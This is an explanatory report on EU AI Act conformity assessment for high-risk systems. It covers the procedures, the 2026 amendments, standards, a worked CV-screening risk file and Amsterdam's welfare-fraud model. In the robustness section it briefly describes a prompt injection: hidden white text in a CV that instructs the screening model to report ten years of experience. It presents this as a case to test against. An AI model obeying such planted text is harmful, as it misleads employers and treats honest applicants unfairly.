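# Evidence requirements for conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems

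## What a conformity assessment is and when evidence is due

A conformity assessment is the procedure for checking whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale in the European Union. Manufacturers of toys, lifts and medical devices have gone through such assessments for decades. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends the method to AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Before anyone buys or uses such a system, its provider must show that it meets requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and several other matters. The provider must also have a plan for monitoring the system afterwards.

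Under EU product law, public authorities mostly check products after they go on sale rather than approve them in advance. The legislator sets general requirements, and the manufacturer designs a product to meet them. The manufacturer then assesses the product or pays an outside body to do so. If the result is positive, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, a short document in which it takes legal responsibility for the product's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the product. It may then sell the product in every member state. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale, can ask for the file supporting the declaration, and they can order a correction or take the product off the market. The AI Act follows this sequence in Articles 43 (assessment), 47 (declaration), 48 (CE marking) and 74 (surveillance).

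An inspector who arrives three years after launch did not see the tests and has to rely on what the company recorded in the file at the time. Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a provider that breaches its duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority or an assessment body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

### Which systems, and who answers for them

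The Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk and subjects both to strict requirements. Annex III lists the first group by use, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals.

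The second group is AI in products covered by the other EU laws listed in Annex I. Such a system is high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of the product, and if the product law requires an outside assessment. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. In 2026 the legislator narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, the Act's requirements apply only through the sector's own legislation.

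The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer, bank or hospital, uses the system under its own authority. The provider bears almost all of the burden of proof, but the deployer generates most of the records of real use. A city that builds a system for its own staff is both provider and deployer. A deployer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. When this happens, the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to hand over adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use from the start.

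### What the provider must show

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, contains the official definition: conformity assessment is "the process of demonstrating whether the requirements" in Chapter III, Section 2 have been met. Articles 9 to 15 hold those requirements. The quality management system and the monitoring plan stand elsewhere in the Act, but the assessment procedures bring them in, so in practice the provider has nine things to show:

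- Article 9, risk management: it has identified the known and foreseeable risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.
- Article 10, data: its training, validation and test data suit the purpose, and it has looked for bias in them.
- Article 11, technical documentation: it has a file that demonstrates compliance with the other requirements.
- Article 12, logging: the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
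- Article 13, transparency: deployers get instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limits.
- Article 14, human oversight: people can understand the system's output, override it and stop the system.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system performs at a suitable level and withstands errors and attacks.
- Article 17, quality management system: the provider has written policies and procedures for staying compliant.
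- Article 72, post-market monitoring: it has a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after launch.

These items call for different kinds of proof. A test can show whether the system writes logs. It can also measure accuracy, but someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough. Compliance with Article 14 is harder to prove because the article concerns what people will do when they use the system, which can't be established by inspecting the software alone.

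### The three routes

The type of system determines who assesses it. For every Annex III use except biometrics, including recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, the provider alone assesses the system, and no outsider sees the technical documentation before launch. Under this procedure, called internal control and described in Annex VI, the provider verifies its quality management system against Article 17 and examines the technical documentation against the requirements. It then checks that the development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

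Annex VII sets out the second procedure, in which a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation and issues certificates. This procedure matters chiefly for biometric systems. According to SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, providers of these systems may choose between internal control and the notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Other providers of these systems must use the notified body. A market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place when the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*.

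AI in regulated products goes through the procedure of the relevant product law, so a medical device containing AI has one assessment, under the medical device rules, with the AI Act's requirements added. The legislator amended this route in 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reproduces the amending articles, which now also require an assessment of the quality management system and apply Annex VII's rules on the notified body's continuing surveillance of that system. The earlier wording applied only the Annex VII rules on examining the technical file. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may also assess AI, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a product law already gives equal protection, so that the corresponding AI Act duty can be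 reduced. If a system falls under both annexes, the product-law procedure prevails.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. The amended text allows this only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. It also states that the high-risk label does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside body. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and manufacturers will probably need guidance on how to do so.

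### The dates, and why they moved

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the product duties to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. Most systems on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly.

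According to Recital 2 of the amending law, the reason is that delays made compliance more burdensome than the legislator had expected. The standards meant to set out how providers could comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment frameworks.

According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The rules on the assessment procedure are in Section 5, and Article 72 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading both have applied since 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, they have had no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, and so no provider has yet had to complete an assessment.

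### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The requirements are deliberately vague. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, and Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data but does not say how to measure this. Harmonised standards are meant to supply these details. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut the presumption but must explain what is wrong. A provider that works without a standard must describe its chosen solutions in its technical documentation and be ready to defend them.

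A standard gives rise to the presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard reflects the law. Providers who buy a standard newly published by the standards bodies can easily miss that it may not yet carry the presumption.

Work on the standards for high-risk systems has run well behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then the August 2025 deadline set by a revised request in June 2025.

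One standard has now been both adopted and cited. EN 18286:2026 specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. Their announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, although it did not yet carry a presumption of conformity. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulatory changes. The Parliament's briefing lists all the other high-risk standards as still in development.

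EN 18286 covers Article 17 but not Articles 9 to 15. This is a limitation because a company with exemplary procedures can still have an inaccurate product. No cited standard yet covers how to test for bias, what to log or how to demonstrate oversight. Article 42 offers partial relief. A system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting of its intended use is presumed to meet one part of the data requirements, and since the 2026 amendment a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. If the gap persists until December 2027, a provider of a biometric system will have no standards to apply for these requirements, so it will need a notified body instead of using internal control. The Commission could prevent this by adopting common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself when standards fail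 to arrive.

People outside the committees have also objected to how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry and questioned the European Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. The Commission replied that it requests the standards, reviews the results and, if the review is positive, adopts the decision that cites them. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, shows that this answer did not fully satisfy her. The concern has substance because, when the law demands "appropriate" accuracy, the committee that writes the standard largely decides what evidence will be enough.

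### Before launch and after

Article 16 requires the provider to complete the assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. A new system has no customers at that point, so there are no event logs from commercial use and no records of overrides or complaints. No new system could pass a first assessment that required these records. The evidence for a new system therefore consists of test results, a demonstrated ability to write logs, and a plan for monitoring.

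For example, a company that wants to sell exam-marking software to universities in March 2028 can report in its file how often the software agreed with experienced examiners on several thousand old scripts, and whether the error rate differed between groups of students. It can use a trial run to show that the system records each mark and each correction by an examiner. It can also include a monitoring plan that has universities report the number of overturned marks after every exam session. It cannot report how many marks the universities' examiners will overturn, because the first session has not taken place.

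The Act's definitions make the same distinction. Testing data are used to confirm a system's expected performance before launch, whereas a post-market monitoring system collects "experience gained from the use of AI systems" after their release. Article 72 makes the monitoring plan part of the technical documentation, so somebody must check the plan before there are any monitoring results. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties begin.

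The plan is more important than its place in the file suggests. If it does not specify before launch which figures the provider needs, and from whom, the records may never be created. For example, the exam-marking company cannot count overturned marks in 2029 if its software stored only the final mark in 2028.

A system that is new to the EU market may already have been in use elsewhere, for example if the provider has sold it there for years. Nothing in the Act prevents the provider from including records from that use in the file, and leaving them out would be hard to defend because Article 9 covers known risks as well as foreseeable ones.

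Operating records enter at six points:

- Real-world tests before launch: under Article 60 a provider may try the system out in real conditions according to a testing plan, an option that the 2026 amendment extended from Annex III systems to many regulated products.
- Updates of the risk file: Article 9 treats risk management as a continuous process and requires the provider to evaluate risks that appear in its post-market monitoring data.
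- Audits by notified bodies: after certification under Annex VII the notified body returns periodically to check that the provider still applies its quality management system, of which monitoring is a part.
- Reassessment after a substantial modification: a change that the first assessment did not foresee, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, requires a new assessment, and by then the system has a record of use.
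- Renewal of certificates: a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, and an extension requires a reassessment.
- Requests from authorities: on a reasoned request the provider must hand over its documentation and give access to the event logs under its control.

The assessment route determines how many of these points apply to a provider. Internal control doesn't involve a notified body, so there is no audit and no certificate to renew. The provider updates its own risk file and carries out its own reassessment. Most Annex III systems follow this route, so outsiders will see their operating records after launch only if a market surveillance authority asks for them or the provider has to report a serious incident.

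## A CV-screening system: the risk file and the technical documentation

Software that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, so its provider goes through internal control. The company in this section and its figures are invented, but its duties come from the legal text. It has 60 employees and wants to launch its tool in February 2028, two months after the Annex III duties begin. The tool reads the CVs for a vacancy, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for fit with the job advertisement and sorts the list. Recruiters look at the top 40% first and decide whom to interview. A language model from an outside supplier extracts jobs, dates and skills from the CVs. A second model, which the company trained on 180,000 past applications, turns these into a score.

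Annex VI describes each of its three checks in one sentence. The provider must check its quality management system, its technical documentation, and whether that documentation matches what the company does in practice. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, explains the checks in more detail in a guide that grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out compliance together with the authorities. The guide is not binding and predates the 2026 amendment. For the documentation, AESIA advises providers to collect the whole file, check that it covers Articles 8 to 15, assess the system against each article and record how they did so. AESIA also expects trials and tests where a requirement calls for them, whereas Annex VI only requires the provider to examine the information in the file.

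### The quality management system

Article 17 lists thirteen aspects that the written policies and procedures must cover (the full list is in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the original law). Some concern the product, such as design control, testing and data management. Others concern the organisation, such as record-keeping, incident reporting and the division of responsibility between managers and staff. For each aspect, the company needs a procedure and evidence that staff follow it. For example, Article 17 requires the provider to specify which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often. A test schedule would be the procedure, and signed test records from recent releases would show that staff followed it.

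The provider must also document how it meets any requirement that harmonised standards do not cover. As of December 2026, that includes almost all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

EN 18286 is a standard for the quality system itself. CEN-CENELEC describe it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation. One annex of the draft sets out how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights, according to *prEN 18286*, a page from the Greek standards body ELOT. The CV company could use this annex to ask trade unions, parents' groups and patients' organisations what tends to go wrong for their members, before it decides which risks to test. Other annexes of the draft match its clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A company that already works to ISO/IEC 42001 can use such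 a mapping to find what is missing, according to *BS EN 18286:2026*, the British standards body BSI's page on the published version. Other companies can extend an existing quality system or build their first one from the standard.

The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, so following the standard helps show that the company has a risk management procedure, but not that it identified the right risks and reduced them enough.

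Providers may scale the effort they put into the quality system to the size of their organisation, as long as it is rigorous enough to make the AI system compliant. Article 63 originally let only microenterprises meet the quality-system duty in a simplified way, but the amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises. For banks that build their own recruitment tools, existing governance rules under financial law count as the quality system, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

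### The nine points of the technical documentation

Article 11 requires the technical documentation to exist before launch and stay up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine points. The table gives an example of what would satisfy each point for the CV tool.

| Annex IV point | Required content | Evidence for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, links to other software, user interface, instructions for use | A statement that the tool ranks applicants for office and technical jobs in Belgium and the Netherlands; a version history; the recruiters' manual |
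| 2. Development | Methods, outside components, design choices, data, oversight needs, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | A data sheet for the 180,000 applications; the supplier's documentation for the language model; test reports with dates and signatures |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Accuracy by job type, language and length of career break; a list of CV layouts that the tool misreads |
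| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this system | A reasoned choice between the possible measures of a good ranking |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the Article 9 system | The risk file, with an estimate, a measure, a test result and a remaining risk for each hazard |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life | A change log that links each release to the tests the company repeated |
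| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of other solutions | EN 18286 for the quality system; the company's own methods for the rest |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The signed declaration, which the company adds after a successful assessment |
| 9. Monitoring | The system for evaluating performance after launch, including the plan | The monitoring plan and the contract terms under which employers supply data |

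Point 2 takes the most work, and the company can't complete it alone because it did not build the language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this problem with developers and compliance staff from a partner bank. They considered a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model, without training it further, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. For such systems they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of questions that a provider can use to collect evidence and find what is missing. The provider remains responsible for compliance even if the model's supplier keeps the training data and design secret, which may leave the provider unable to document them. They leave an empirical evaluation of the checklist to future work, so it is unknown how much it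 improves a real file.

The Act's remedy is a written agreement under Article 25, in which the supplier and the provider specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. A small company has little power to negotiate one with a large model developer, but it can still test the model from outside, for instance by comparing the dates the model extracts from 2,000 CVs with dates people entered by hand. This would be good evidence of accuracy, but would not reveal what data the supplier used. The company should also fix the model version in the contract, because its test reports would no longer describe the model in use if the supplier changed it.

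The company has 60 employees, so it may use a simplified form for the documentation. The original Act already gave small and medium-sized enterprises this option, and the 2026 amendment extended it to small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown that category. A firm that wants to simplify must use the form that the Commission is to establish, and notified bodies must accept it. The CV company will not deal with a notified body, but AESIA considers the form sufficient for the documentation to conform. The form shortens the description of the evidence but does not change the duties to manage risks, examine data and test the system.

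Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, in this case until February 2038. The same period applies to the quality-system documents and the declaration. By then most of the people who ran the tests will probably have left, so it is sensible to keep the individual test results as well as the summaries. On a literal reading, the period runs from launch, so it can end while employers are still using the tool.

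### One risk from the first estimate to later review

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9* sets out the steps of risk management, where risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates how serious they are in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then takes measures to address them, tests the system and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Data from post-market monitoring can start the process again. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and inform or train deployers. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

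Suppose the company suspects that its tool ranks qualified applicants with career breaks too low. The model learned from the decisions of recruiters who may have passed over such applicants. Two of its inputs, months since the last job and experience gained in the past five years, also count against anyone who has recently been away from work.

To estimate the risk, the company tests the tool in June 2027 on 4,000 applications that it did not use for training. Experienced recruiters, who see neither the employment dates nor the tool's scores, judge 1,200 of the applicants to be qualified. Of these, 200 have had a career break of at least a year. The tool places 82% of the qualified applicants without a break (820 of 1,000) in the top 40% of the list, but only 62% of those with a break (124 of 200). The company expects its customers to receive 100,000 applications in the first year, about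 5,000 of them from qualified people with career breaks. With the same gap of 20 percentage points, about 1,000 of these people would miss a place in the top 40% that they would have had if the tool treated them like other qualified applicants. They could lose the chance of a job, and since women take more breaks to care for children, the ranking might amount to indirect sex discrimination. The company rates the risk as high.

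**Measures.** The company removes the two inputs and uses total relevant experience instead. It retrains the model after recruiters have reassessed 12,000 of the old applications without seeing the dates. The screen also shows recruiters ten randomly chosen applicants from the lower 60%. The manual warns employers not to add a filter for continuous employment, a foreseeable misuse.

**Thresholds and test.** Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. On 1 September 2027 the company records that the gap in the final test may not exceed 5 percentage points, and that the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the gap may not exceed 8. The confidence limit guards against a lucky result in a small sample. In October the company tests the new version on 12,000 fresh applications, 3,600 of them from qualified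 people. The tool places 81% of the qualified applicants without a break in the top group (2,430 of 3,000) and 78% of the qualified applicants with a break (468 of 600).

The gap has fallen to 3 points. If the company treats the applications as independent, the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 3,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 600), or about 1.8 points. The upper limit is 3 + 1.645 × 1.8, or about 6 points, so the tool passes. With the same percentages but only 1,000 and 200 qualified applicants, as in the June sample, the upper limit would have been 8.2 points and the tool would have failed. An inspector therefore needs to know the sample size as well as the gap.

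Whether the tool passes also depends on the metric. In the October test, 25% of the applicants with a break were qualified, compared with 31% of the others. Suppose the tool put the same share of unqualified applicants from each group, about 23%, in the top 40%. Then 53% of the top-ranked applicants with a break would be qualified, compared with 62% of those without one. The gap is more than 8 points, so the tool would have failed if the company had applied its 5-point limit to this measure. To close the gap, the company would have to set a higher cutoff for people with breaks, and more of the qualified ones would then miss the top group. New York City's law on hiring algorithms instead compares how often a tool selects members of each group, and by that measure the gap is about 4 points.

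This conflict is general. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on automated tools for building hiring models, explains that the common fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied at once when the groups' underlying rates differ. The company has to defend its choice of metric under point 4 of Annex IV. It could argue that its metric measures the harm it wants to prevent, which is a recruiter never seeing a qualified person.

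**Remaining risk.** With a gap of 3 points, about 150 qualified applicants with career breaks would still miss a place in the top group each year, or about 300 at the upper confidence limit. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical threshold. Under internal control, the provider makes that judgment. The head of product signs a note accepting the risk because the gap is within the limits and recruiters also see some lower-ranked applicants.

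**Trigger for review.** The company will reassess the risk if the gap in real use exceeds 5 points over four quarters, or if an update to the language model changes how the tool reads employment dates. To measure the gap, it needs recruiters to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the ranking, because otherwise it would not learn how many low-ranked applicants were qualified. The company combines four quarters because a quarterly sample of 1,500 applications would contain only about 75 qualified people with employment breaks.

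### Evidence on data, accuracy and robustness

The career-break problem began in the training data. Article 10 requires the provider to document where the data came from, how it labelled and cleaned them, and what it assumes they measure. The CV company treated interview invitations as a sign of suitability, but an invitation shows only that a recruiter chose to interview the candidate. A good data sheet would state this assumption and cite the later blind judgments that tested it.

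The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and must reflect the setting in which employers will use the tool. The company can compare the training data with the applications it expects its customers to receive. If French-language CVs make up 4% of the training data but a quarter of the expected applications, the company needs test results for French CVs and probably more data. It could also limit the tool's intended purpose to CVs in Dutch and English, as long as its sales staff keep to that limit.

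The tool can work out career breaks from the dates on a CV, but to find out whether people who were away because of illness fare worse than others, the company would need health data, which EU law specially protects. The 2026 amendment moved the rules on using such data for bias tests from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The company may use health data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An inspector in 2033 therefore cannot repeat the test on the same data, so the report must describe the sample, method and results in enough detail for someone to judge the test without the data.

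Under Article 15 the company must declare its accuracy figures in the instructions for use. In the October test the tool placed 80.5% of qualified applicants in the top 40% of the list. A random order would place about 40% of them there, so the tool is clearly useful, but this does not show that its accuracy is "appropriate". A comparison with the employers' current method, such as a keyword search or manual sorting, would be better evidence.

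To test robustness, the company can save the same 1,000 CVs in several layouts and file formats and count how many applicants move into or out of the top group. Article 15 also covers deliberate manipulation, such as hiding white text on a white page that instructs the language model to report ten years of experience. The company could measure how often this works by testing several hundred manipulated CVs. If the company later retrains its model on its customers' interview decisions, the tool's own rankings will have influenced the new training data. The Act requires safeguards against such feedback loops in systems that keep learning after launch.

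Companies that build their models with commercial automated tools may have to design many of these tests themselves. Narayanan examined eight such tools using hiring data and found that very few displayed fairness metrics for separate groups. Most provided little help in finding bias.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) offer a more systematic way to choose tests in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They group the Act's duties under eleven requirements. Seven come from the principles for trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the Commission, and the others are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They break each requirement into smaller parts and assign verification methods to each, drawing on standards, audit manuals and research. Every method is either a control, which checks a procedure or safeguard, or a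 test, which measures behaviour. They also note whether each method applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

For robustness, Buscemi and colleagues propose five tests and two controls. The tests include stress testing, simulated attacks, and checking whether the model's confidence matches its actual performance. The CV company could notice from this list that it had tested manipulated CVs but had no way to detect a change in the kinds of CVs it receives. For human oversight, all seven methods are controls, such as confirming that a person can override the system. None of them measures whether people do override it when it is wrong. The method sets no pass marks, so a provider still has to decide how good a result must be. Buscemi and colleagues describe it as a reusable reference that is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and they illustrate it with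 a system from the car industry.

### Comparing the file with practice

The last check in Annex VI is whether the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with the technical documentation. AESIA recommends giving this task to qualified staff who know the system. At the CV company, a developer could confirm that the version on sale no longer uses the months since an applicant's last job, and that the October test used this version. Timestamps in the code archive can show that the company recorded its thresholds before it ran the test.

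The same check can reveal a monitoring plan that the company can't carry out. The company's plan relies on employers to judge 1,500 applications per quarter. If the standard sales contract doesn't oblige them to do this, the company must change the contract or find another source of data before it signs the declaration. AESIA adds that the provider must document the whole internal procedure and keep the record available for the market surveillance authority.

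### The dispute over self-assessment

When the tool goes on sale in February 2028, nobody outside the company will have examined this evidence. The company chose the metric, the limits and the test data, and its head of product decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. A much weaker correction could have passed with a limit of 10 points. The people who made these choices also have a financial interest in launching on time.

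Under Annex VII, a notified body can challenge such choices by demanding further evidence or by running its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and it must refuse a certificate if the system does not comply. Annex VI contains nothing comparable. AESIA writes in its guide that the assessment counts as carried out and passed once the provider has completed the three checks. Presumably it means that the checks must have gone well, but it does not explain what happens if they don't.

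Product law tolerates a low rate of accidents with power saws, but it is much less clear that a company should decide how much discrimination is tolerable. Punzi and colleagues cite legal research that finds parts of the product-safety model hard to reconcile with the protection of fundamental rights. Anti-discrimination law applies alongside the AI Act, so a court could still rule against an employer whose tool had passed its assessment.

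The case for self-assessment rests largely on enforcement after launch. The provider is legally responsible for its declaration and faces fines if the system does not comply. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and the data sets and, under stricter conditions, to the source code. Outside assessors are also scarce, and requiring them for every recruitment, credit and education system could delay products for years. While the standards are missing, an outside assessor would have no official number for acceptable accuracy or bias and would have to use its own judgment, though it would be more independent than the provider.

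These are good reasons not to demand a notified body for every system now, but they do not fully answer the criticism. Fines deter dishonesty better than they deter a lenient choice of tests, since a company can choose a convenient metric and report the result truthfully. The fines are also modest for small firms, which face the lower of the Act's two ceilings. If the CV company has a turnover of €8 million, it can be fined at most €240,000 for breaching its duties as a provider. Authorities also need a reason to open the file, and a rejected applicant usually does not know how the tool ranked her, let alone how it ranked others with career breaks. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer in certain cases, but one person's explanation will rarely reveal a gap of a few percentage points between groups.

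Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses, including recruitment. It must consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well internal control has worked, it will need market surveillance authorities to request files from providers that nobody has complained about.

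## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: laboratory tests and a live pilot

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it and then tried it on real applicants, where bias reappeared against different groups. Each stage is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder, carries their story on its website as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method behind it. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent it their tests and received only totals.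 The journalists acknowledge that they had to trust these totals and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

The pilot ended before the AI Act became law, so nobody assessed Smart Check under it. A similar system would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits. The city would be both provider and deployer, so it would assess the system itself.

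### What the model predicted

Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center story. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases by having a model, rather than a caseworker, make the first selection. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

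Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict "investigation-worthiness" rather than proven fraud. The city admitted that this label left room for subjective interpretation, so the model was in effect predicting a judgment by city staff.

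### How the city measured and corrected bias

Lighthouse Reports published error figures for the original model by nationality. Each measure answers a different question.

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of applicants does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
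| False positive rate | What share of applicants who need no investigation does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the choice made the gap look smaller. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among people who needed no investigation, they were 70% more likely. The results differ because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants.

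Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which developers rarely do, and found that caseworkers, unlike the model, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

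To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applicants with a non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to investigation-worthy cases and more to the others, and it did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and the label, which reduced the influence of proxies for nationality. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

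However, the correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate, as well as the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants. The city's bias analysis had not covered parenthood. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that this technique does the most harm to small groups in which the predicted trait is more common. Overall accuracy and measures of parity do not reveal this harm, so the paper recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after the correction.

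### The pilot and its results

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model during a pilot in 2023. The pilot lasted from April to August according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications. Both could be partly right. According to the Algorithm Register entry, an enforcement employee checked each flagged application before anyone investigated it, and other staff handled the unflagged ones and could still refer them. People therefore saw every application, but apparently nobody made a separate first selection to compare with the model's.

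Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Applicants with children fared worse than others too. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than the old process, but it flagged more. It was also no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

In the city's more favorable summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight on errors because it uses counts the city supplied for each group. But if caseworkers made no parallel selection, any comparison with them had to use results from another period, and neither account can firmly establish which process performed better.

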